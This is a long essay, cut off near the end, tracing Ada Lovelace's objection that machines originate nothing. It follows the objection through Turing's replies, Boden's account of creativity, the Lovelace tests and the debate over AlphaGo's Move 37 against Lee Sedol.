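# Ada Lovelace's objection in debates over machine creativity, from Boden to generative AI

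## What Lovelace wrote and how Turing answered

The Lovelace objection is the argument that a computer originates nothing because it does only what people have ordered it to do. It is named after Ada Lovelace (1815–1852), an English countess who in 1843 published a long commentary on a calculating machine that nobody had built. One sentence of that commentary became the standard reason for denying that computers can be creative. The mathematician Alan Turing named the objection in 1950 and tried to answer it. The philosopher Margaret Boden later divided it into four questions, and people now raise it against generative models, which train on large collections of text, images or other data and produce new items of the same kind.

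The machine was the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s. It would have stored numbers on columns of gear wheels and taken its instructions from punched cards, like those that control the pattern in a Jacquard loom. The same machinery could have done different calculations with different cards, which makes the Engine the first design for a general-purpose computer. Babbage never completed it.

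### The sentence in its place

In 1842, the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea published a memoir in French describing Babbage's Analytical Engine. Lovelace translated it into English and, at Babbage's suggestion, added seven notes, lettered A to G, which were together longer than the memoir.

Note G, the last of these *Notes by the Translator*, opens with a warning that people who meet a new subject tend first "to overrate what we find to be already interesting or remarkable" and then, when they discover that they expected too much, to undervalue what is really there. Lovelace then wrote the famous sentence: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She explained that the engine can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can carry out analysis, roughly the algebra and calculus of her day, but it has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations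 or truths".

The sentence therefore addresses the first half of Lovelace's warning, against overrating the engine. She addressed the other half, against undervaluing it, a few lines later, when she predicted that recasting formulas for the engine would shed new light on many mathematical subjects and so influence the theory.

In Note A, Lovelace considered what the engine could do with things other than numbers. She wrote that if someone could express the relations of pitched sounds in the engine's notation, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". That is a large condition, but she evidently saw no conflict between saying the engine might compose music and saying it originates nothing.

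Note F matters more for the later debate. In it, Lovelace insisted that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as the series of operations was known. Her example was a set of about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the moon's motion. Earlier calculations had disagreed even about the sign of fourteen, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. The engine would remove the errors of computation. She ended the note by suggesting that people might invent laws for series arbitrarily, set the engine to work on them, and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She considered this no more than "a kind of philosophical amusement", but she plainly thought it possible.

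### Her own example

In a letter of 10 July 1843, Lovelace asked Charles Babbage for the data and formulas she needed to include Bernoulli's numbers in one of the notes. She wanted to show the engine working something out without its "having been worked out by human head & hands first". Babbage later recalled that he wrote out the algebra and that she sent it back after finding a serious mistake.

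The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions that turn up in the general formulas for sums of powers, such as 1² + 2² + 3² and so on. One can calculate each from those before it. Lovelace chose a relation that does this and set out the steps for n = 4, where it reads:

0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + A₅B₅ + B₇

The B's are Bernoulli numbers in her numbering. The A's depend only on n. As Two-Bit History's *What Did Ada Lovelace's Program Actually Do?* (2018) sets them out, they are:

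- A₀ = −½ × (2n − 1)/(2n + 1)
- A₁ = 2n/2
- A₃ = 2n(2n − 1)(2n − 2)/(2·3·4)
- A₅ = 2n(2n − 1)(2n − 2)(2n − 3)(2n − 4)/(2·3·4·5·6)

With n = 4 and the three earlier Bernoulli numbers filled in, the arithmetic is short.

| Term | Value of A | Value of B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ | −7/18 | – | −7/18 |
| A₁B₁ | 4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A₃B₃ | 14 | −1/30 | −7/15 |
| A₅B₅ | 28/3 | 1/42 | 2/9 |

The products add up to 1/30, so B₇ must be −1/30. (Mathematicians now call this number B₈.)

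Lovelace's table breaks the calculation into twenty-five operations. Operations 1 to 6 build A₀. Operation 7 subtracts one from n; if the result is zero, the calculation is finished, and otherwise the engine continues. Operations 8 to 10 form the product A₁B₁, and operation 11 adds it to A₀. Operations 13 to 23 then form the next product and add it to the total, and for n = 4 the engine goes through this group twice. The same twenty-five cards work for every later number in the sequence.

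The published table also contains an error, possibly a printer's. Two-Bit History reports that a translation of the table into the programming language C gave wrong answers, and traces the fault to operation 4, where the division is upside down. With everything else done as Lovelace intended, this changes A₀ to −9/14 and gives 139/630 for B₇. An engine that followed the printed operations exactly would therefore have produced a number nobody intended.

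### Two readings of "originate"

B₇ is easy enough to calculate by hand, so a better test of whether the engine originates anything is a Bernoulli number thousands of places later in the sequence, which nobody has ever calculated. Nobody, including the person who prepares the cards, knows the value until the fraction appears on the wheels. Yet the cards and starting values, which people supplied, determined it before the first wheel turned.

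Whether that counts as originating depends on how the objection is read. On the *authorship reading*, whatever is new in the output belongs to the people who instructed the machine. The distant Bernoulli number may be new, but the credit goes to whoever derived the relation and arranged the cards. On the *novelty reading*, a machine's output is never really new or surprising. Someone can accept the first reading and reject the second, agreeing that a machine's results are new and surprising but giving the machine no credit for them.

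Lovelace's text supports the authorship reading much better. She limited the engine to what people know how to order it to do, and she denied that it could find relations, such as the one that links the Bernoulli numbers. She did not deny that it could produce results unknown to its users, and in Note F she all but advertised this. One phrase in Note G is evidence against this reading. She gave the engine the job of "making available what we are already acquainted with", which, taken strictly, would rule out any new results. Given the lunar coefficients and the arbitrary series, though, she most likely meant that we are acquainted with the laws but not with everything that follows from them.

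### Turing's replies

Lovelace's notes reached Turing through Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist. Hartree found them in a volume that Babbage's son published in 1889, and he quoted the sentence in a 1949 book. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) lists "Lady Lovelace's Objection" as the sixth of nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

Turing began with Hartree's comment that Lovelace's sentence leaves open whether someone could build electronic equipment that learns, although the machines of her time did not seem to have this property. Turing agreed, and added that Lovelace had described what the evidence gave her reason to believe and had no duty to claim more. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other machine of the same broad kind (any "discrete-state machine", in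 his terms). If one of those can originate something, then in a sense the engine could have done so too. This does not show that any machine does originate anything, but it means that Lovelace's sentence, on either reading, does not prove that machines cannot.

Turing next took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can "never do anything really new". He answered this novelty reading with the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun, and asked who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. He claimed only to parry the objection "for a moment". His argument is stronger than he suggested, but as a reply to the authorship reading. If credit for a machine's output always goes to those who instructed it, then credit for a pupil's work should go to the teacher, and hardly anyone accepts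 that. A defender of the authorship reading has to explain how a programmer's influence on a program differs from a teacher's influence on a pupil.

Turing preferred a version of the objection on which a machine can never "take us by surprise", and he answered it from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He attributed most of these surprises to his own haste. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result. His reply refutes the novelty reading if surprise is the test of novelty, but it also shows that surprise is a weak test. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers from those already seen. The program could keep surprising its users, but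 probably no one would call it original.

Turing did not expect to silence his critic, who he thought would probably say that the surprise came from a creative mental act on Turing's part and would "reflect no credit on the machine". This is the authorship reading again, with the credit now going to the observer. Turing answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act whether the source is "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". That is a fair reply, because if the observer's contribution cancels the machine's credit, it cancels the credit of human artists too. But the book is an awkward example, because when a book surprises us we credit its writer rather than the paper, and the critic wants to say the same about the machine. Turing declared the line of argument closed because it led back to the question of consciousness, which he had treated separately.

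Turing then argued that people think machines cannot surprise them because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this assumption, which leads them to see no merit in merely working out consequences. Lovelace's relation and the first few Bernoulli numbers logically determine the millionth, but someone who has them still doesn't know what it is. So the fact that instructions determine an output is no reason to think the output cannot be new. This seems to be Turing's strongest answer to the novelty reading, though Lovelace had already made much the same point in Note F.

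Later critics have complained that Turing changed the subject from originating to surprising. *An Enchantress of Number?*, a 2024 article on Lovelace's mathematics in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society, describes his examples of surprise as "rather lame". In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix argues that surprise and originality only sometimes coincide. On her account, originating something takes much more than surprising people. One must interpret their shared web of expectations and challenge it while staying intelligible to them. The complaint is fair to Turing's paragraphs on surprise, but the rest of his reply deals with orders.

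Near the end of the 1950 paper, Turing returned to the claim that a machine can only do what we tell it to do, and answered it with the idea of a learning machine. Instead of writing a program to simulate an adult mind, one might write a simple one to simulate a child's and then educate it. A reward signal would make the preceding behaviour more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. In ordinary computing the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Given this, Turing wrote, the view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do seemed strange.

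Here Turing answers the authorship reading directly. Lovelace's limit was what we *know how* to order, and a teacher who could not have written the behaviour down did not know how to order it. A defender of Lovelace can reply that somebody still wrote the child program and chose the rewards, and Turing himself granted that the machine's basic rules of operation never change, whatever it learns. But this is a weaker claim, because it credits people with setting up a process that led to the result rather than with the result itself.

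Turing addressed that fallback position the following year in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951. He accepted Lovelace's dictum as a description of how people actually used computers, since a mathematician plans the whole procedure in advance and is more pleased the less doubt there is about the outcome. Lovelace had written that the machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and the rest of the passage tempts readers to conclude that it can do only what we know how to order. Turing thought that stronger claim was false. A machine can do only what we order, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but people can give orders without knowing what will result, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be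 "inclined to say that the machine had originated something", and would not claim that the originality lay entirely with them.

"Inclined" is the right word, because Turing is making a judgement about who deserves the credit, not offering a proof. The comparison with a seed supports only half of his case. A gardener who knows no botany deserves no praise for the shape of the leaves, but it doesn't follow that the seed does. Similarly, the makers' ignorance weakens their claim to the result but doesn't establish the machine's. Turing's only hint about what would establish it is the word "interesting", which at least excludes the program with the sixteen-figure numbers. Later tests of machine creativity that rely on surprise have the same gap.

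Writers since Turing have added the "only" that he found missing from Lovelace's statement. In a 1994 commentary replying to Boden, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord gave the objection as "computers originate nothing; they merely do that which we order them", by way of programs, to do. When he used this version again, he called it a charitable paraphrase. It adds "merely", drops "know how to", and refers to all computers instead of one unbuilt engine, which reduces the objection to the barest form of the authorship reading. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on machine creativity, uses Bringsjord's paraphrase as the epigraph to its introduction and attributes it to Ada Lovelace. The paragraph below the epigraph gives her real claim about the engine correctly, but then reports that Turing "asserted that machines can never take us by surprise",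 an opinion he had raised in order to reject it.

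## Boden's four questions and three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) also supplied the missing "only", in square brackets, when she quoted Lovelace in *The Creative Mind* (1990, second edition 2004). She accepted that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, and thought the point important. But as an argument that computers have nothing interesting to do with creativity, she found it "too quick and too simple", because it runs together four different questions. She called them the Lovelace questions:

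1. Can computational ideas help us understand how human creativity is possible?
2. Could computers ever do things that at least appear to be creative?
3. Could a computer ever appear to recognise creativity, for instance in a poem?
4. Could a computer really be creative, or would the originality always belong entirely to the programmer?

Boden answered yes to the first question, gave a guarded yes to the second and third, and said she would probably answer no to the fourth.

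Boden cared most about the first question, since her subject was the human mind. A theory of creativity written as a program can't be as vague as one written in ordinary words, because the program has to work. If a program that follows certain rules can improvise acceptable jazz, then a brain carrying out similar computations could too. A psychologist who doubts that brains work this way has a specific theory to dispute.

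Her second answer was guarded for practical reasons. She thought it unrealistic to expect a program to match Chopin or Donne, and doubted that one could even write a schoolgirl's letter to her best friend. People draw on their own experience for much of what they create, and she thought building all of that into a machine wouldn't be worth the effort. The makers of today's language models don't build it in by hand, so this part of her case is out of date. The third answer followed from the second, because a program that appears creative must, to some extent, be able to judge its own work.

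### The fourth question

Boden thought the first three questions were about facts and psychological theory, while the fourth was partly about what we would choose to do. She argued that even if computers met every scientific criterion for creative intelligence, we would still have to decide whether to give them the moral and intellectual respect we give each other. She expected to decide against it. But she considered the decision irrelevant to her purpose, because programs could still do apparently creative things, and studying how they do them could teach us about people.

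Her final chapter lists four arguments for answering no:

- **The brain-stuff argument:** brain tissue can support intelligence, but metal and silicon can't. Boden found this inconclusive, because we hardly know how brain tissue does it. Nobody puzzled about intelligence, she noted, "ever exclaimed 'Sodium – of course!'"
- **The empty-program argument:** the symbols in a program mean nothing to the computer. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this by imagining himself in a room, matching Chinese characters by shape according to an English rule book. People outside read his output as sensible answers, but he understands none of it.
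- **The consciousness argument:** no computer could conceivably be conscious.
- **The non-human argument:** it would be morally absurd to regard computers as truly intelligent.

None of these is the authorship reading of the Lovelace objection, although Boden's wording of the fourth question includes it. A computer might be conscious, made of the right stuff and capable of meaning, yet still owe every idea to its programmer. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the introduction she wrote for the second edition, Boden listed "it's the programmer's creativity" among the common reasons for denying creativity to computers, but declined to argue about it there.

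Boden's answer to the fourth question changed. In *State of the art* (2000), a short article for psychologists, she imagined a reader protesting that computers can't really be creative and replied, "For the record, I agree with you", adding that her reasons might be quite different from the reader's. By 2009, in *Computer Models of Creativity*, she called the question "currently unanswerable". She wrote that it depended on the nature of meaning, on whether a scientific theory of consciousness is possible, and on whether people could ever accept a computer into the human moral community. She told even her youngest readers not to expect definitive answers in their lifetimes. A New Art Examiner review of her book *Creativity and Art* quoted her as "content to leave the question of 'real' computer creativity open".

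This change is smaller than it looks, because someone can think a question has no agreed answer and still lean one way. But the 2009 version gives more weight to meaning and consciousness, and whether a machine has either is not up to us.

### New, surprising and valuable

Boden defines creativity as producing ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. The requirement of value excludes Turing's program with the sixteen-figure numbers, which could surprise its users indefinitely without producing anything worth having. Science alone can't determine what is creative, because value depends on social judgements that vary between groups and change over time.

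Boden distinguished two senses of "new". An idea is *P-creative* (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and *H-creative* (H for historical) if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. She imagined a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is P-creative, while Shakespeare's was also H-creative, assuming he didn't borrow it. Boden thought psychologists should study P-creativity because the puzzle is how anyone can have a thought they have never had before, and this is no easier to explain when someone else had the thought first.

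She also distinguished three kinds of surprise, each with its own kind of creativity. Something can surprise us because it is unlikely, like an outsider winning the Derby. *Combinational creativity* produces this kind of surprise by joining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. For example, sleep and knitting are both ordinary, but few people would put them together. The combination is valuable because it makes sense, since sleep mends a worried mind as a knitter mends a torn sleeve.

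The second kind of surprise comes when an idea fits a style we already know, but we had never noticed that the style allowed it. Boden called such a style a *conceptual space*, a structured way of thinking whose rules, often unstated, determine which ideas are possible. Examples include sonnets, tonal harmony and theories in chemistry. *Exploratory creativity* means finding new ideas within such a space. A street artist who draws a new portrait every day in the same style is exploring, and the best scientists and composers do the same for most of their working lives.

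The third kind is astonishment at an idea that seemed impossible. It comes from *transformational creativity*, which changes the rules of the space. Boden's main example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who in 1858 had proposed that organic molecules are based on strings of carbon atoms. Benzene did not fit this theory. In 1865, dozing by the fire, he imagined atoms twisting like snakes until one seized its own tail, and he concluded that the benzene molecule is a ring. Nobody could have had that idea as long as every molecule had to be an open string. Once Kekulé dropped that requirement, chemists had a new field to explore.

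Boden admitted that exploration and transformation have no clear boundary, because any change to the rules, however small, allows something that was impossible before. She suggested counting minor adjustments as exploration, so someone has to judge in each case whether a change is minor.

### "Only what its program tells it to do"

Boden used these distinctions to answer the usual modern form of the Lovelace objection. She again granted that a computer does only what its program enables it to do, but argued that enabling a result is different from specifying it. If programmers could specify everything their programs do, she pointed out, there would be no bugs.

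Her favourite example was AARON, a drawing program that the painter Harold Cohen had been developing since the late 1960s. It first made line drawings and later coloured images, which galleries around the world have exhibited. Cohen described himself as a first-class colourist and AARON as a world-class one, and said it used colour schemes he would not have had the courage to try. If he was right, he can't have put those colour schemes into the program one by one. Cohen was not an impartial judge of AARON's quality, but his testimony is good evidence that its results went beyond anything he would have specified.

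AARON is a problem for the novelty reading but much less of one for the authorship reading, since Cohen wrote the rules. Boden seems to have accepted this. In the discussion of her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), a reader argued that there is always a human behind what a computer does. Boden agreed that "the human programmer is ultimately responsible" and objected only that programmers often can't predict what their programs will do. In an interview with the British Academy Review, she similarly said that robots "do what they are designed to do" but might come up with solutions that don't suit us.

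Boden also acknowledged how much people had contributed to some of the most impressive programs. BACON was the first of a family of discovery programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had been developing since the mid-1970s. These programs used historical measurements to rediscover laws including Boyle's, Ohm's and Kepler's third. BACON first looked for a constant quantity or a straight-line relationship, and if it found neither, it tried ratios and products. In Boyle's law, for example, the pressure and volume of a gas both vary, but their product stays constant at a fixed temperature.

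Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine had no power of anticipating analytical relations, but these programs found relations that nobody had given them. Boden noted, however, that they were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". The early physicists' great achievement was to ask whether mathematics could describe physical events, whereas BACON's programmers had already told it to look for mathematical patterns. She therefore classed these programs as exploratory. Most of their discoveries were also only P-creative, although one was a more general version of Black's law about heat.

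Boden thought a program could transform a space instead of just exploring it, because it may contain rules for changing its own rules. The usual method is a *genetic algorithm*, which makes random changes to a set of programs, keeps the ones that score best, and uses them as parents for the next round. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program worked this way, except that a person did the scoring by choosing one or two favourites from twelve images. It could nest one image-making program inside another, so a new image might look nothing like its parent. Boden thought the program "almost too transformational", because it could never keep to one style long enough to explore it. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes in his own system. It produced images that he said he could not have imagined, but they were still recognisably in his style.

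Some theorists objected that even a program like this can't produce anything fundamentally new. They argued that a genetic algorithm might improve an artificial eye, but no eye will ever appear if the programmer didn't include light among the things the system can respond to. Boden thought an experiment had already refuted them.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits whose output repeats at a steady frequency. The circuits were meant to oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. A genetic algorithm generated ways to wire ten transistors together, and a computer set up each design as a real circuit by opening and closing electronic switches, then scored its output. Because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, Layzell also rewarded any strong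 output, even noise, to get evolution started.

Ten of the twenty evolutionary runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits got high scores without oscillating stably. They were acting as radio receivers, amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with the circuit board's metal tracks serving as an aerial. These waves were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement for the circuits to score well.

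Some of the oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. (Boden says this happened with the radio, but Bird and Layzell reported it for the oscillators.) The researchers had trouble explaining how any of the oscillators worked, and when they simulated one with all the stray electrical effects they expected, it failed to oscillate.

This is strong evidence that a machine can do things its makers did not know how to order, but weaker evidence of creativity. The radio was a failure as an oscillator that the scoring rule happened to reward, and the researchers worked out what it was and found it interesting. If creativity requires value, people supplied all the value here. The result also depended on physical hardware. Bird and Layzell argued that a simulation could not have done the same, because whoever writes a simulation has to decide in advance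 what the sensors can respond to. Boden concluded only that such transformations sometimes happen by accident, and still doubted whether anyone could produce one on purpose.

### Bringsjord on understanding and consciousness

In 1994 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Boden's *Précis of The creative mind* with commentaries by other researchers. In his commentary, which contains the "merely" version of Lovelace's sentence, Selmer Bringsjord answered Boden's four questions "No, not really", "Yes, obviously!", "Yes, obviously!" and "No".

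Bringsjord first argued that Boden could not separate the fourth question from the first. Searle's reason for answering no to the fourth is that running a program only moves symbols around and never produces understanding. If he is right, writing programs is unlikely to tell us how Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, because Shakespeare understood his words. Bringsjord pointed out that Boden had acknowledged this connection in her final chapter, where she said Searle's view implies that the answer to the first question is at most "perhaps, but not at a fundamental level".

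The argument works against people who share Searle's reason, but Boden's own probable "no" didn't depend on that reason. If the fourth question is about whom to admit to the moral community, refusing to admit computers has no bearing on whether computational ideas explain human thought. Even on Searle's view, "No, not really" seems too strong. A program might show how a mind searches for a rhyme or notices an analogy without explaining how the words come to mean anything. That explanation of creativity would be incomplete but useful.

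Bringsjord's second argument was a version of the consciousness argument. He argued that creativity requires an inner point of view and that no computer could have one, so no computer can be creative. He supported the first premise by arguing that an author has to adopt the characters' points of view to write sophisticated stories, and that only something with its own point of view can do that. He expected Boden to cite the story-writing programs in her book. He answered that he had spent three years leading a well-funded project that tried to build a storytelling program with the same techniques, and that the experience had convinced him they would not work.

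This would show at most that writing fiction requires consciousness, since no one has to adopt a character's point of view to find a proof or a molecule. It also fits badly with his answer to the second question, "Yes, obviously!", which he defended by imagining future computers that write novels worthy of Balzac. If computers could do this, either sophisticated fiction does not require a point of view or some computers have one, and either would contradict one of his premises. He could reply that the novels would only seem sophisticated, but it is hard to see what a reader could find missing from them.

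### Bundy on proofs and rules

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, was much more sympathetic. He agreed that computational ideas can explain creativity but doubted that Boden had correctly identified what separates real creativity from "mere novelty". He read her as saying that real creativity means mapping, exploring and transforming conceptual spaces, and that merely generating something new from an existing space doesn't count.

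His counterexample was the work of Larry Wos and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, who had used automated theorem provers to settle open conjectures, many of them suggested by human mathematicians. The programs applied a standard rule of inference over and over, with a few simple guidelines, and sometimes generated millions of intermediate formulas before they found a proof. Some of the proofs appeared in mathematics journals. Under Boden's account, these proofs were merely novel, because the axioms and the rule of inference already defined the space. But when a human mathematician proves a conjecture that others have failed to prove, we normally call the proof creative, even though it too may only combine accepted rules within an existing theory.

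Bundy considered two repairs. One was to count a result as creative if it comes from a little-explored part of a large and complex space. This would also deal with the opposite problem, that some transformations are trivial. Deleting an axiom from group theory, for example, changes the rules but usually leads to nothing interesting. The other was to require self-reflection. Mathematicians think about their methods as they work and sometimes invent new ones, which their colleagues may value more than the proof itself. Wos's programs did not examine their own methods or invent new ones.

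Boden's later definition counts more of what machines do as creative. *Creativity in a Nutshell* describes anyone who comes up with a new idea within a style of thinking as creative in the exploratory sense, however large or small the space. A surprising machine proof that mathematicians value would then be H-creative, which matters more now that AI systems prove famous conjectures. But a program that mechanically works through millions of formulas also counts as exploring, just as a thoughtful mathematician does. People who object to calling such a program creative probably want something like the self-reflection that Bundy proposed.

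His other criticism was more damaging. If a conceptual space is a grammar, a set of rules for generating ideas, then a second set of rules can modify the first, for instance by adding or deleting axioms. Transforming the original space is then just generating a new item from a higher-level space. So if generating an item from a space is mere novelty, transforming the space is too.

Boden replied to the commentaries in the same issue of the journal, and returned to this point in *Computer Models of Creativity* when answering a similar argument by the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins. She wrote that exploration leaves all the initial rules of the space unchanged, while transformation alters some of them. This is a reasonable way to distinguish the two terms, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Boden went on to say that genetic algorithms change other rules "while remaining unchanged themselves",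 and these unchanging algorithms are the fixed higher level the critics had in mind.

Bundy argued this point with an example from rugby in the National Humanities Center discussion of 2010. A team that finds a new tactic is exploring the rules. The International Rugby Board transforms the rules, but it does so by exploring a higher-level space of possible rule changes, guided by concerns such as safety and making the game attractive. He argued that with computers, a human programmer has invariably built this higher-level space and so has done "the tough part". This is a more precise version of the authorship reading, in which the programmer gets credit for the space where the machine looks for new rules, even if nobody foresaw what it would find.

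Boden conceded more this time, agreeing that the distinction between exploration and transformation isn't sharp and that her description of it might be misleading. She also agreed that the programmer normally defines the higher-level space, but thought this was arguably untrue of genetic algorithms, because the space itself evolves. That reply seems too generous to most such programs, since the programmer still chooses which changes are possible and often how to score them. The evolved radio supports her better, because the radio waves were not part of anything the experimenters had specified.

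She also suggested that the answer can depend on how we describe the space. We could treat all Western tonal music since the Renaissance as a single space, which composers explored until Schoenberg abandoned tonality. Or we could count the earlier step from melodies in a single key to melodies that change key as a transformation. Both descriptions fit the same music, so anyone who says that a machine has only explored a space needs to say which space they mean.

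## Move 37 and tests based on surprise

Selmer Bringsjord, with Bello and Ferrucci, turned the Lovelace objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The three researchers complained that this encourages programmers to trick the judge. They proposed the Lovelace Test, which depends instead on whether the people who built a machine can account for what it produces.

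Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, set out its conditions. A machine passes if:

1. it produces some output;
2. it does so by a process it can repeat, not through a hardware fluke;
3. its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so.

The third condition improves on Turing's criterion of surprise. Users of his program with the sixteen-figure numbers could not predict its answers, but he could have explained every one.

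Riedl also reported the criticism that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build the machine could explain its output given enough time, even if that meant working out what data had led a learning system to produce it. This criticism is right if tracing the calculation step by step counts as an explanation, since no ordinary computer could then pass. But if an explanation has to give reasons that a person can follow, a large neural network might pass with almost everything it does, including the dull things.

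In a podcast interview that appeared as Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord said the test needed updating for deep learning. He would now appeal to an ideal observer with "total command of everything that's gone into this system", and the machine would pass only if this observer still could not explain its output. That seems to rule out ordinary computers, because someone with total command could follow every step. Bringsjord compared the observer to neuroscientists, who have no idea how John Updike's brain produced a page of a novel. But neuroscientists lack total command of the brain, and someone who had it might be able to explain the page, so he holds machines to a stricter standard than novelists.

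Riedl replaced the test with one that a machine could pass. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and some constraints, for example a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is the chosen type of work and meets the constraints, whether or not it is any good. To compare machines, each evaluator adds one constraint at a time until the machine fails, and the score is the average number of rounds passed. No story generator could pass in 2014, but today's language models handle such requests routinely. This is a useful test of ability, but it measures how well a machine carries out orders, which has little to do with Lovelace's point.

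### Du Sautoy's version

In *The Creativity Code* (2019), the Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy proposed what he called a new test, which he also named the Lovelace Test. An algorithm must originate a creative work of art by a repeatable process, and the programmer must be unable to explain how it did so. These conditions are nearly the same as those of the 2001 Lovelace Test, but du Sautoy also required the result to be new, surprising and valuable, which is Boden's definition of creativity. He asked only whether the programmer can explain the output, not whether someone with the programmer's knowledge and resources could, which makes his test easier to pass.

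Du Sautoy then added "one extra step" before a machine could count as truly creative. Its output must not simply express the creativity of the coder or whoever built the data set. This extends the authorship reading of the Lovelace objection to training data. He was right to make it a separate step, because a programmer who can't explain a result might still deserve credit for it.

His main example was a move in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles. In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played black and Lee resigned after 211 moves, according to the game records at CWI, a Dutch research institute.

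AlphaGo's Move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally make this move nearer the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, which lets the opponent take more territory underneath. In the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37*, a player who had watched the broadcast recalled that the commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

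### How AlphaGo found the move

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the choice. The paper, published in January, covers the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, so some details may have changed before the match with Lee.

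DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. For every legal move, this network gave the probability that a strong human player would choose it. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind used the copy to generate 30 million new positions, each from a different game, and trained another network on them to estimate who would win from any position.

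During a game, a search combines these parts. For each move it considers, it keeps three numbers: P, the probability from the network trained on human games; N, how often the search has tried the move so far; and Q, the average evaluation of the positions it led to. These evaluations combine the winner-predicting network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of Q + u, where

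u is proportional to P/(1 + N)

The bonus u directs the search towards moves that people would play, but a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.0001. Once the search has tried the first move 2,999 times, its bonus has fallen to 0.3/3,000, which equals the bonus of the untried move. So the search can try even a very unlikely move. If that move leads to good positions, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

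The famous figure of one in 10,000 comes from Google's account just after the match, which gave it, "based on our data", as the chance of a human playing Move 37. The Nature paper appeared before the match and doesn't contain the figure. It presumably came from the part of AlphaGo that estimates such probabilities, a network trained on human games. If so, the figure is a prediction about players like those on the server, not a count of how often people had made such a move. Google DeepMind's project page later dropped the reference to humans and gave one in 10,000 as the chance of the move "being used", which makes the move sound like a lucky accident.

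Google gave the same probability, one in 10,000, for Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. Since a human played that move, a probability that low can't show that a move is beyond human imagination.

### Was it new, surprising and valuable?

Du Sautoy thought Move 37 clearly met all three criteria. In a 2019 podcast interview with the novelist Joanna Penn, he called it "incredibly creative". The move broke a rule that Go players learn, it astonished the commentators, and it had value because it ultimately won the game.

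Newness is the easiest of the three criteria to meet. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found that by Move 21, 99% of professional games had departed from every earlier game in their records. Almost any thirty-seventh move is therefore new in the literal sense. Move 37 stood out because it went against accepted style.

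The surprise was real, but it depended on the observer. In the LessWrong discussion, the main developer of KataGo, a newer and stronger Go program, reported that one of its recent networks gives Move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. In an earlier analysis for AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

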